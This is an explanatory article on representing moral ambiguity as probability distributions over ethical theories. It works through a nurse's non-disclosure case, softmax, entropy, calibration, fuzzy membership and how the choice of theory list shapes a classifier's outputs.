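# Modelling moral ambiguity as probability distributions over ethical theories: what such distributions can and cannot capture

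## Ethical theories, text classifiers and probabilities

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers commonly sort these theories into three families, consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, each of which contains more specific versions called subtheories. Most systems that computer scientists have built to handle moral questions take a description of an act and return one verdict, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Some computer scientists now build classifiers that instead return a theory distribution, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each theory, that add up to one. For a given case, the output might be 50% consequentialism, 30% deontology and 20% virtue ethics.

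### The three families

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either those of the act itself or those of something connected with it, such as a general rule requiring acts of that kind. The best-known version is utilitarianism, whose classic proponents counted pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a broken promise. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, and having made the promise has no moral weight of its own.

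Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions of deontology hold that some choices are wrong no matter how much good they would do. On these views, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others.

Virtue ethicists start from character. A virtue such as honesty is a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel and choose in certain ways, and to do so for the right reasons. It also requires practical wisdom, the understanding that lets a well-meaning person do the right thing in a particular situation.

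These families overlap. Any plausible theory addresses consequences, rules and virtues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) points out, and theorists differ in which they treat as basic. A consequentialist can praise honesty as a trait that yields good results, and a deontologist can praise it as the trait of people who reliably do their duty. A virtue ethicist declines to define honesty in terms of anything more fundamental. This overlap makes texts hard to sort by theory, since a supporter of any of the three could write a sentence about harm to a patient.

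### A nurse withholds a diagnosis

Suppose a nurse knows a frightened patient's diagnosis but does not tell her, even though the patient is an adult who can make her own decisions. Nurses face versions of this problem. For *How paediatric nurses frame the ethics of non-disclosure directives*, El Ali, O'Neill and Gillam (2025) interviewed 26 Australian nurses about being told to keep information from seriously ill children. The nurses thought lying was wrong and the children should know, but also that it was not their place to tell them.

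Each of the three families can supply a reason for keeping quiet, so three nurses could do the same thing for three different reasons. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) use almost the same example in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*: a person may withhold information to minimise harm (utilitarian), to uphold an institution's rules (deontological), or to protect someone vulnerable (ethics of care, which they count under virtue ethics).

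The families can also disagree. Kant believed in a strict duty to tell the truth even where it does harm, and *The Ethics of Truth-Telling in Health-Care Settings* (Zolkefli, 2018) draws the deontological conclusion that staff should tell competent patients the truth regardless of the consequences. Zolkefli also describes a critically injured man who wakes up after a car crash and asks about his wife and daughters, who died in it. If the news could kill him, a consequentialist may think a lie justified until he is out of danger. A virtue ethicist may well object to the lie, because people with practical wisdom do not think they are doing someone a favour by hiding a hurtful truth that the person really needs. The American Medical Association's code for physicians is also stricter than the consequentialist would like, since it accepts withholding information without the patient's knowledge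 or consent only in emergencies where the patient cannot make an informed decision.

### From a text to three numbers

Suppose a classifier takes a written description of the nurse's act and returns 0.5 for consequentialism, 0.3 for deontology and 0.2 for virtue ethics. These figures are invented, but a classifier would produce such figures by the usual method of text classification, the task of assigning a category to a piece of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) treats this as the same kind of problem as sorting mail and grading homework.

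A program can only do arithmetic on numbers, so the first step turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is often hundreds of entries long. Developers usually take this vector from a language model already trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. In the simplest design, the second step computes one score for each theory. The program multiplies every entry of the vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

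$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

These scores are called logits. According to the Princeton NLP course notes, a higher logit means the model is more confident that the document belongs to the class. Training adjusts the weights until the scores favour the labels attached to a set of example texts. It doesn't apply Kant's or Mill's theories at any step. The weights record which features of a text tended to go with which label.

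Scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so a third step, softmax, converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the nurse's description gets scores of 0.916, 0.405 and 0, their exponentials are about 2.5, 1.5 and 1. They add up to 5, and dividing each by 5 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The formula's probabilities must sum to one, so one theory's probability can rise only if another's falls, and a case that all three theories explain very well cannot get 0.9 for each. The output also depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding ten to all three does not change it. A description that strongly resembles the training examples for every theory can therefore get the same distribution as one that resembles none of them. Even a text with no moral content, such as a recipe, would get three probabilities that sum to one.

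### Entropy, margin and the triangle

Two summary measures come up whenever people discuss such outputs. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the nurse the three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, which makes about 1.03 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The maximum for three theories is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, so the case has 94% of the greatest possible spread even though one theory holds half the probability. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities:

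$$M(p) = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

Here it is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A few other distributions help to show how the two measures behave.

| Consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics | Entropy (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the nurse) | 1.03 | 0.2 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 0 |

The even split between two theories has a margin of zero, so it appears more ambiguous than the nurse's case, but its entropy is a third lower because virtue ethics has zero probability. The ranking of cases by ambiguity therefore depends on the measure. Neither measure depends on which theories are involved, so swapping the probabilities of consequentialism and virtue ethics would change neither.

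Both formulas appear in *Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next. It picks those with the smallest margin or the highest entropy, because the model's predictions are least certain for them. By themselves, the two numbers measure only this uncertainty. Researchers have to show separately whether high entropy also marks a case as morally difficult.

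The set of all theory distributions is called the simplex. With three theories, it is a triangle with one theory at each corner. Aijaz and colleagues start from a three-dimensional space with an axis for each theory, where every case lies on a flat triangle because its probabilities sum to one. The nurse's case can be plotted on an equilateral triangle of height 1, with consequentialism at the top, deontology at the bottom left and virtue ethics at the bottom right. A point's distance from each side then equals the probability of the theory at the opposite corner. The nurse's case lies halfway up, slightly left of the vertical midline. Its distance from the centre is about a quarter of the distance from the centre to a corner.

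When Aijaz and colleagues plot their own cases in this triangle, entropy falls towards the corners and rises towards the centre. This pattern follows from the formula and would appear for any three labels, moral or otherwise, but the positions of the cases are informative.

### Why replace a verdict

The complaint against single verdicts has two parts, and the evidence for them is of different strength.

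The first is that a single verdict hides disagreement. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, assembled 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgements by other users. Earlier researchers working with this forum typically reduced the replies to one label, either the majority judgement or that of the most upvoted comment. A dilemma on which 55% of users approve then looks the same as one on which everybody does. Russo and colleagues kept the shares and found that the language models they tested came close to the human split where people largely agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the GPT models missed the share of approving judgements by about 0.34 on average. Calling a majority label "correct" also overstates its authority. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people check moral reasoning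 by language models, counts a verdict as correct if it matches a benchmark's label, but states explicitly that such labels reflect a consensus of annotators rather than absolute moral truth.

The second part of the complaint is that a verdict hides the reasons behind it. Aijaz and colleagues object that a program may call an act unethical without indicating why or which school of thought the judgement fits. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) adds the practical worry that a model can reach a decent-looking decision through bad reasoning and then go wrong on new cases. The Reddit data suggest that people's reasons vary widely. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people cited into 60 groups, and the ten most common accounted for only 35.2% of all mentions, compared with 81.6% for the top ten in the models'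 explanations.

None of this yet favours ethical theories in particular. Russo and colleagues used one distribution over verdicts and another over values, without any ethical theories. Aijaz and colleagues maintain that established theories capture the ethical perspective on an act better than values or principles do, but they did not compare the two in the experiments with their classifier, which was built on 450 cases. The case for abandoning the single label is solid, but the case for replacing it with three families of theory so far rests mostly on philosophical tradition.

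### Explaining a judgement and judging an act

Aijaz and colleagues define their task as predicting which combination of theories best explains a decision and the reasoning in the text. This is a question of interpretation, different from whether the nurse acted rightly.

Suppose one colleague defends the nurse because the news would have thrown the patient into a panic just before treatment. Another condemns the nurse because a patient who does not know her diagnosis cannot seek a second opinion or put her affairs in order, and may be imagining something worse. Zolkefli lists both of these last points among the benefits of disclosure. Both colleagues argue from consequences, so a good theory classifier should give each a high figure for consequentialism, despite their opposite verdicts. Deontologists can also disagree with each other. One might cite the duty to be truthful, and another the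 patient's right not to know, if she has asked the staff to spare her the details. We therefore cannot infer the verdict from the theory, or the theory from the verdict, since the three nurses who kept quiet did so for three different reasons.

A theory label also depends on which reasons the text includes. Samway and colleagues gave language models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist and eight deontological types. On the same kind of dilemma, reasoning written before the decision leaned towards deontology, while explanations written after it leaned towards consequentialism. Likewise, a description of the nurse that dwells on the patient's fear might get a different distribution from one that dwells on the hospital's policy, even if the nurse did the same thing in both.

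Philosophers distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what moral views people hold and why, from normative ethics, the study of which acts are right. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language processing and found that researchers often present their work as descriptive, then move into normative ethics by building models that judge new situations. Critics made this objection to Delphi, a model whose developers intended it as descriptive ethics. Only 26 of the 92 papers mentioned any of the three families.

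People can make the same mistake with a theory classifier by reading 0.5 for consequentialism as half an approval, or as a 50% chance that the nurse was right. There are several rival accounts of what the 0.5 measures, depending on how the developers obtained their labels, but none of the three numbers measures rightness. Aijaz and colleagues blur this somewhat when they describe a case's position as also expressing confidence that the act is right or wrong. Their diagram needs additional coloured regions to show right, wrong and grey, and the act they plot counts as wrong only once someone has chosen to judge it by consequentialism. To get from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a verdict on the nurse, one would need to know what each theory implies about this act and have a rule for combining the answers.

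## Deciding what the probabilities mean

A figure of 0.5 for consequentialism in the nurse's case could mean at least five things. It could be the chance that consequentialism is the reference label, the one developers treat as correct when they train or test the classifier. It could be the share of annotators who would choose consequentialism for this case. It could be someone's credence, or degree of belief, that consequentialism is the correct ethical theory. It could also be the degree to which the nurse's reasoning belongs to the category "consequentialist", or the weight of consequentialist reasons in a justification that mixes several kinds. The softmax calculation is the same whichever meaning the developers intend.

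| What 0.5 stands for | What would make it accurate | What could show it wrong | What a uniform output would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the reference label | Of many cases with a top figure of 0.5, half have the predicted label | A match rate well above or below half | The classifier cannot tell which label the case has |
| Share of annotators | Half of a stated population would choose consequentialism for this case | A large sample of that population divides differently | People split evenly three ways |
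| Credence in consequentialism | A stated person believes the theory to degree 0.5, or ought to | The person's other judgements, or the arguments available, point to another figure | Equal belief in each theory |
| Degree of membership | The reasoning half fits the category, by an agreed standard | Judges who consider this category alone find a full fit, or none | An equal fit with all three, which may be close or poor |
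| Weight of reasons | Consequentialist reasons supply half the support for the decision | Readers who weigh the reasons find that others do most of the work | Each kind of reason counts equally |

The five figures could differ for the same case and all be accurate. Suppose the nurse writes that the news would cause panic before treatment and that the consultant told her to wait. The classifier has seen many such notes, nearly all with the reference label "consequentialism", so the chance that this note has that label is 0.95. Sixty per cent of annotators would choose that label. The hospital's ethicist has a credence of 0.2 in consequentialism. The note contains a complete consequentialist argument, so its degree of membership in consequentialism is 1, but the instruction mattered more to the nurse, so the weight of the consequentialist reason is 0.3.

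### Model confidence and human disagreement

Baan and his co-authors think that researchers in language processing often run two of these meanings together. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), they write $f(k;x)$ for the probability that a classifier gives to label $k$ for text $x$, and $Y$ for the label that the text actually has. Researchers who treat the output as model confidence look only at the largest probability, $\pi(x)=\max_k f(k;x)$, and at the label $\delta(x)$ that has it. They want the following to hold for every value $q$:

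$$\Pr\left(Y=\delta(X)\mid \pi(X)=q\right)=q$$

Under the usual definition of calibration, if a classifier makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. This is an average over many cases, and it doesn't use the nurse's 0.3 and 0.2.

Other researchers treat the output as a forecast of human label variation, the way people divide over a label. They want a different condition to hold, for every label and for each text separately:

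$$\Pr(Y=k\mid X=x)=f(k;x)$$

Here the left-hand side is the share of a population that would choose label $k$ for this particular text.

A classifier can meet the confidence condition and still be badly wrong about how annotators divide. Suppose it gives consequentialism a probability of 0.5 in two cases, and that 80% of annotators would choose consequentialism in one case but only 20% in the other. If the reference label comes from one annotator picked at random, the prediction "consequentialism" will be right half the time across the two cases, as the 0.5 requires. But it misstates the share of annotators who choose consequentialism by 30 percentage points in each case. The conflict is greater if the reference label is the majority's choice. When 55% of annotators choose consequentialism, a perfect predictor of the majority label should return 1 rather than the 0.55 that would describe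 the split.

The standard explanation of calibration is that if a model gives an event a probability of 70%, the event should happen 70% of the time. This doesn't specify what the "event" is. As Baan and colleagues point out, it could be that people choose a certain label or that the model's prediction turns out correct.

Some researchers want to model human disagreement separately from the model's own error, for several reasons. Training normally searches for the single setting of the weights that makes the observed labels most probable. This produces one function from texts to probabilities, with no estimate of whether the function is right, so ordinary training does not make the output a guide to the model's own errors. The output is better suited to predicting how people's labels vary, but the model can learn this variation only if the data contain it, and most datasets record one label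 per text. The two kinds of uncertainty also serve different purposes. A hospital might want the system to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, or it might want a fair picture of how people see the case. A uniform output does not help in choosing between these, because it could mean either that every label is plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction.

Baan and colleagues would therefore use the distribution to represent variation in human labels and estimate the model's reliability separately. Developers could train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, represent uncertainty about the first model's weights, or measure how far a new text lies from the training data. For the nurse, the output might then be an expected split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, with a warning that the training data included few hospital cases.

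The human split is also hard to measure. Baan and colleagues say it is unclear how many annotations are enough or how to tell real disagreement from carelessness, and a pooled figure can misrepresent the groups inside it. If every nurse chose deontology and every patient chose consequentialism, an even split would describe neither group. Baan and colleagues also accept that testing a model for a property it wasn't designed to have can be useful, so a good calibration result still has some value.

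The best recent measurement of how far apart the two quantities lie in practice comes from images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares the entropy of human votes on photographs with the entropy of the outputs of eight vision models trained on one label per photograph. The rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. For 50.4% of the photographs of objects and animals, all eight models agreed on a label even though the annotators disagreed. I would discount that figure somewhat, because about 50 people labelled each photograph and one person's mistake counts as disagreement.

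The correlations are less sensitive to a stray vote, and they are too low for a developer to use an ordinary classifier's confidence in place of annotator shares. The match was closer for photographs of facial expressions, which may be a better comparison for moral texts because their labels are more subjective. Even so, on 33.5% of those images the eight models agreed while the annotators were divided.

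### Believing a theory and weighing its reasons

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty use numbers over theories differently. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a decision-maker who has a credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. These may be the credences the person actually has or ought to have, and they need not be precise. In either case they are a particular person's credences, whereas a classifier's output is not tied to any person.

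Whether consequentialism is correct is a general question, so a person's credence in it should stay the same from one case to the next, unless a case teaches them something about the theory. A classifier might give consequentialism 0.5 for the nurse and 0.9 for a dispute about taxes a second later. That is sensible for a tool that sorts arguments, but it means the figures can't be read as one person's credences in the theories, which methods for acting under moral uncertainty take as their input.

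Annotator shares cannot be treated as credences either. A Kantian can recognise a utilitarian argument and label it correctly without believing it. People can also disagree without being unsure. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked five annotators to judge whether a statement followed from a caption, rate their confidence from 1 to 6 and explain their answer. When the group split three to two, average confidence was still 4.67, compared with 5.39 when all five agreed. An even split over the nurse could likewise come from two groups of people who are each fairly sure of their answer.

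The same annotators then judged the statements again with a photograph in place of the caption. Of 850 pairs of explanations that Riedler and colleagues sorted by hand, 157 had the same label but different reasons. The task had nothing to do with ethics, but it shows that people's reasons can change while their labels stay the same, so label shares are a poor guide to the weight of those reasons.

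Weight also differs from credence, and a single number per theory cannot represent both. MacAskill and colleagues separate certitude, how sure someone is of a moral claim, from importance, how much the claim matters if true. Someone can be confident that they have a weak reason to satisfy a whim, but unsure whether they have a strong reason to save a stranger's two children at the cost of their own child. The nurse may be sure that sparing the patient a bad afternoon counts for a little, but unsure whether the patient has a right to the truth, which would count for a great deal.

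The closest technical counterpart to a weight of reasons is the "description degree" in Geng's (2014) *Label Distribution Learning*, which is the proportion of a full description that one label accounts for. A face can express both happiness and surprise, and Geng treats every label with a degree above zero as correct. On this reading, assigning 0.5 to consequentialism means that consequences make up half of a complete account of the nurse's justification, and it doesn't imply any doubt.

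It is difficult to measure what share of a justification each reason supplies, because reasons such as avoiding panic and fulfilling a duty have no common unit. Researchers could ask annotators to divide 100 points among the reasons, or delete the consequentialist sentences and ask how much weaker the justification becomes. These methods can disagree. If either of two reasons would be enough alone, annotators may give each 50 points, even though deleting one leaves the decision fully justified.

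### Whether the numbers should add up to one

Requiring the numbers to sum to one suits some of these quantities much better than others. It suits the chance that a theory matches the reference label when each case has exactly one such label. It also suits the share of annotators who choose each theory when each annotator chooses only one. If annotators may choose several, the shares can total more than one.

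Credences over rival theories also sum to one, provided that the theories exclude each other and the list is complete. Three families are hardly a complete list, since someone may suspect that a hybrid theory is correct, or that none is. Decision theorists have a similar problem with possibilities they failed to foresee, and Dominitz and Manski (2026) discuss adding a catch-all state for "none of the above" in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. Suppose a person has credences of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16 in the three families and 0.2 in something else. Rescaling the first three to fit three outputs gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which no longer reflect the person's doubt about the list.

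Weights of reasons add up to one if each is a share of the total, but here too Geng has to assume a complete set of labels. Shares also leave out how strong the reasons are overall. Two equally weak reasons get 0.5 each, and so do two equally strong ones.

In fuzzy set theory, an item can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Each set has its own degree of membership, so the degrees, unlike probabilities, can total less than one, exactly one or more than one, as *A note on the potentials of probabilistic and fuzzy logic* (2022) states. Dominitz and Manski illustrate the difference by asking what happens if one figure changes and everything else stays the same. The question makes sense for a degree of membership but not for a probability, because at least one other probability must also change to keep the total at one.

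*Fuzzy Label* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with a landscape photograph. When the photograph's labels are treated as a probability distribution, they include 0.35 for scenery, 0.18 for mountain and 0.22 for water. When each label has its own degree of membership, the values are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. Mountains and water are part of what makes the picture scenic, so making them share a fixed total with "scenery" creates what the researchers call a "false mutual exclusivity".

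Moral reasoning can likewise fit several theories at once. Suppose the nurse's reasoning fits consequentialism fully, deontology to degree 0.6 and virtue ethics to degree 0.4. Dividing each degree by the total of 2 gives the familiar 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reasoning that fits the theories to degrees 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 gives the same result, although it barely fits any of them.

Probability and membership also differ in how they combine. According to *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013), a probability is a degree of belief in a claim that is either true or false, while fuzzy logic deals with claims that can be partly true. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, the degree to which the nurse's reasoning is both consequentialist and deontological is the smaller of the two memberships, here 0.6. But if the labels are mutually exclusive, the probability that both apply is zero. A distribution over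 such labels therefore cannot represent overlap, even when it spreads probability evenly across them.

Some kinds of partial membership add up to one. *Statistical Models for Partial Membership* (Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani, 2008) uses the example of a person of mixed Asian and European ancestry. Being certain that someone has mixed ancestry is different from being unsure what their ancestry is. A DNA test could remove the uncertainty but could not change the mixture. The paper's model makes the memberships sum to one, which works for ancestry because a larger European share leaves a smaller Asian one. An argument for following a rule because it protects patients doesn't divide this way, since appealing to consequences doesn't make it appeal any less to a rule.

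Developers who want degrees of membership would have to collect them differently. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, measures membership by the proportion of people who say yes when asked whether an item belongs to a single category. He distinguishes this from typicality, which is how good an example the item is. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin, but it is just as much a bird. Theory classifiers' scores may well mix the two, because they depend on how closely a text resembles training examples. An unusual consequentialist argument could get a low score for consequentialism even though it is fully consequentialist.

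### The case for one flexible set of numbers

Aijaz and colleagues switch between several of these meanings. They describe a case's three figures as "degrees of membership" in the theories and call the set a "fuzzy partition of unity", meaning that the memberships sum to one. Elsewhere they call the figures probabilistic priors, and they treat a concentrated distribution as a sign of greater confidence. The figures came from the language model DeepSeek V3, which the researchers chose because its scores agreed best with those of human annotators.

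Their argument for the sum-to-one rule is that an ethically ambiguous act must map to at least one theory, but that requires only that at least one membership be above zero. The rule does have a precedent in fuzzy clustering, which sorts data into overlapping groups. Krishnapuram and Keller (1993), in *A possibilistic approach to clustering*, note that the standard method also makes memberships sum to one. They call this a "probabilistic constraint" and propose a version that reads memberships as degrees of possibility instead.

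The best argument for a single flexible representation is practical. It lets Aijaz and colleagues place a case near several theories at once, see which theories are the leading candidates to explain it, and refer highly uncertain cases to people. For that last purpose, it may not matter much whether the uncertainty arises because annotators would disagree, the theories overlap or the classifier was trained on few similar cases, since a person should review the case anyway. A single set of probabilities is also easy to produce, and because it follows the rules of probability, researchers can analyse it with standard statistical tools.

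This is a reasonable defence of a screening tool, but the person who receives a case needs to know why the tool flagged it. If the material is unfamiliar, the classifier needs more training data or should decline to classify it. If two theories overlap, the report should include both, and if people disagree, the next step is to find out who disagrees. Screening will also miss any case that fits two theories fully if the training labels always name the same one, because the classifier will learn to return that label with high confidence. Aijaz and colleagues found that their classifier was more accurate when it was more confident, which supports reading the probabilities as chances of matching a label. They also take low confidence to indicate moral ambiguity or overlap, which they could test by collecting separate yes-or-no judgements about each theory.

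## Choosing the theories and collecting the labels

Developers have to choose a set of theories before they can ask anyone which ones fit a case. Aijaz and colleagues chose fifteen subtheories, five for each family, and gathered 30 cases for each.

| Family | Subtheories |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, preference utilitarianism, negative utilitarianism, ethical egoism |
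| Deontology | Kantian deontology, Ross's prima facie duties, divine command theory, contractualism, rights-based deontology |
| Virtue ethics | Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic virtue ethics, ethics of care |

Preference utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, and negative utilitarians put reducing suffering ahead of adding happiness. Ethical egoists hold that people should advance their own interests. W. D. Ross thought we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and must weigh them against each other in each situation. Thomistic virtue ethics combines Aristotle's virtues with Christian theology.

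*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, uses a shorter list that is not grouped into families: Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlonian contractualism and Gauthierian contractarianism. The last two have similar names but disagree about what makes a rule binding. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractarians hold that the moral rules are those that self-interested people would accept in a bargain because each gains from it.

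### Where a theory belongs

Aijaz and colleagues put contractualism under deontology, with good reason. Like a Kantian, a contractualist doesn't add up benefits across people, so small gains for many patients cannot outweigh one patient's serious complaint. But contractualists judge how serious a complaint is by what a principle does to each person. To decide whether the nurse's patient could reasonably reject a principle that lets staff hide a diagnosis, they would ask how being unable to plan would harm her. An annotator could easily label that argument consequentialist. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), a proposal for technical governance, keeps contractualism apart from all three families and treats it as a relation between those who make rules and those who live under them, whether the rules concern conduct or outcomes.

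Care ethics is harder to classify. Caring is a character trait, which is a reason to group care ethics with virtue ethics, and Aijaz and colleagues expect care ethics and Aristotelian ethics to converge in some cases. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) lists care ethics separately from virtue ethics, as a theory that bases moral judgement on relationships and the responsibilities they create. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* groups it with discourse ethics, whose supporters test norms through discussion among the people affected. A virtue ethicist might ask what an honest and kind nurse would do, while a care ethicist might ask what this patient needs from this nurse.

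Rule utilitarianism also overlaps with deontology. *Multi-Agent Debate* notes that the broader view, rule consequentialism, is typically seen as a combination of utilitarianism and deontology. A nurse who writes "I followed the disclosure policy because such policies do the most good" has given a rule utilitarian argument, but annotators who read only as far as "policy" will choose deontology. Religious arguments fall into two families, since an appeal to God's commands counts as deontology and an appeal to Aquinas's virtues counts as virtue ethics.

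Both lists leave a lot out. The fifteen subtheories don't include contractarianism or discourse ethics, and *MoReBench* omits care ethics, rights-based views and every form of consequentialism except act utilitarianism. Confucian virtue ethics is the only entry on either list drawn specifically from outside Western philosophy. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and that they could have selected any set of subtheories. They chose theirs to cover the philosophical discussion while keeping the computation practical.

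These choices also affect the probabilities, so they matter more than they would if developers used the labels only to sort an archive. Suppose a classifier gives a nurse's note 0.4 for care ethics, 0.3 for act utilitarianism and 0.3 for Kantian deontology. Virtue ethics has the highest probability if the developer files care ethics under it, but gets nothing if care ethics is a separate theory. If the list omits care ethics and the scores of the other theories stay the same, softmax gives consequentialism and deontology 0.5 each. Grouping also changes the probabilities for the *MoReBench* list, where an even split gives each framework 0.2. If a developer files both contract theories under deontology, deontology gets 0.6 and the other two families get 0.2 each.

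### How the list changes the entropy

Splitting a theory into near-duplicates also makes a case look more ambiguous. Suppose consequentialism and deontology each have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The developer now replaces consequentialism with act and preference utilitarianism. The text contains nothing to separate these two, so each gets 0.25, and the entropy becomes

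$$-0.5\ln 0.5-2(0.25\ln 0.25)=0.347+0.693=1.04$$

The margin has also risen from 0 to 0.25, so what was a tie is now a clear win for deontology, even though nothing about the case has changed. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, as researchers often do to compare lists of different lengths, doesn't solve the problem. The result falls from 100% for two classes to 95% for three, so by this measure the case has become slightly less ambiguous.

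This example assumes that the two new classes share the old one's probability. If each gets the same score as deontology instead, softmax gives all three a third, and the consequentialist total rises from a half to two thirds. Balanced datasets make this more likely, because when a case contains little evidence for any label, a classifier's output tends towards the label frequencies in its training data. In the benchmark of 450 cases, each family has 150. If a developer moved the 30 contractualist cases out of deontology into their own family, deontology would have 120, and the classifier's baseline probability for it would fall.

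Aijaz and colleagues included some close neighbours on purpose. They expected Kantian and rights-based deontology to overlap, for example, because they wanted to represent pluralistic reasoning. Some of the spread over their fifteen subtheories is therefore a result of how they drew up the list. Developers can measure that part with a standard identity:

$$H(\text{subtheories})=H(\text{families})+\sum_f p_f\,H(\text{subtheories within }f)$$

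In the example, the split between the two families contributes 0.69 nats of entropy, and the split within consequentialism contributes $0.5\times0.69$, or 0.35. Reporting the two figures separately would show whether a text is ambiguous between consequentialism and deontology or only between two kinds of utilitarianism. But the first figure depends on the choice of families, so separate reporting doesn't settle where care ethics belongs.

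### Exclusive classes or separate answers

*ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) presents an ontology for applied ethics, which is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them. Under one of its rules, nothing can belong to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all at once. This is reasonable for theories, but a nurse's explanation can draw on all three.

Instead of using softmax, developers can have the program answer a separate yes-or-no question about each theory, using a function called the sigmoid:

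$$q_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Each answer depends only on that theory's own score, so adding preference utilitarianism to the list doesn't lower the figure for deontology. For the nurse's scores of 0.916, 0.405 and 0, the sigmoid gives 0.71, 0.60 and 0.50. If we subtract five from every score, softmax still returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the sigmoid figures all fall to 0.02 or less. A recipe can therefore get a low figure for every theory, and a case that all three theories explain well can get a high figure for each.

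Developers can't get this benefit by replacing softmax in a finished classifier. Training with softmax fixes only the differences between the scores, so their absolute level has no meaning. Developers would have to train the classifier on a yes or no for every theory in every case. With fifteen subtheories and 450 cases, that requires 6,750 judgements from each annotator. People asked fifteen times per case whether a theory applies may also start to say yes too easily.

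Softmax is still suitable for identifying the theory a writer mainly relies on, but separate outputs are better for identifying every theory the writer uses. Separate outputs can also be converted into shares later. For example, dividing 0.71, 0.60 and 0.50 by their total gives shares of about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, but the original outputs can't be recovered from the shares.

### What stands for a theory in the data

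Annotators have to infer a theory from signs in the text. *ApplE* links consequentialism to an act's consequences, deontology to rules and principles, and virtue ethics to the agent's moral intention, since a good intention gives some insight into character.

*Moral Compass*, a 2025 paper from an overlapping group (Aijaz, Batra and colleagues), cites *ApplE* for its features but swaps the theories that two of them represent. It uses moral intention to represent deontology, on the grounds that intentions emphasise duty, and the principles that an act upholds or violates to represent virtue ethics. In their 2026 paper, Aijaz and colleagues return to *ApplE*'s pairing of intention with virtue ethics and principles with deontology.

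The swap can change a result. In *Moral Compass*, the features feed into a score for each act, which is a weighted sum of its consequences, principles and intention. One example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit either five people or one. The researchers give consequentialism a weight of 0.6, virtue ethics 0.3 and deontology 0.1. For letting the trolley hit the five, the consequences score −0.8, the principles −0.7 and the intention 1:

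$$0.6(-0.8)+0.3(-0.7)+0.1(1)=-0.59$$

They count this as morally wrong because it lies outside a "grey" band of about ±0.40. If intention stands for virtue ethics and principles for deontology, as in the 2026 paper, the same weights give

$$0.6(-0.8)+0.3(1)+0.1(-0.7)=-0.25$$

which falls inside that band. The act, the scores and the importance of each theory are all the same. Even within *Moral Compass* the notation is inconsistent: the symbol that the researchers define as the weight for deontology multiplies the principles in this example, although principles stand for virtue ethics.

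The 2026 labels did not come from this scoring formula, so the swap alone doesn't make them wrong. But it does raise the question of validity, or whether a label measures what its name suggests. Intention and principles are weak signs of any particular theory. Kantians care about the principle on which a person acts, which is close to an intention, and virtue ethicists care about acting for the right reasons. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026), which compares encyclopedia articles on the three theories, lists the importance of intention among the points that deontology and consequentialism share. Principles are also a weak sign because theories can share them. *ApplE* treats stealing as a violation of non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, and consequentialists object to harm too.

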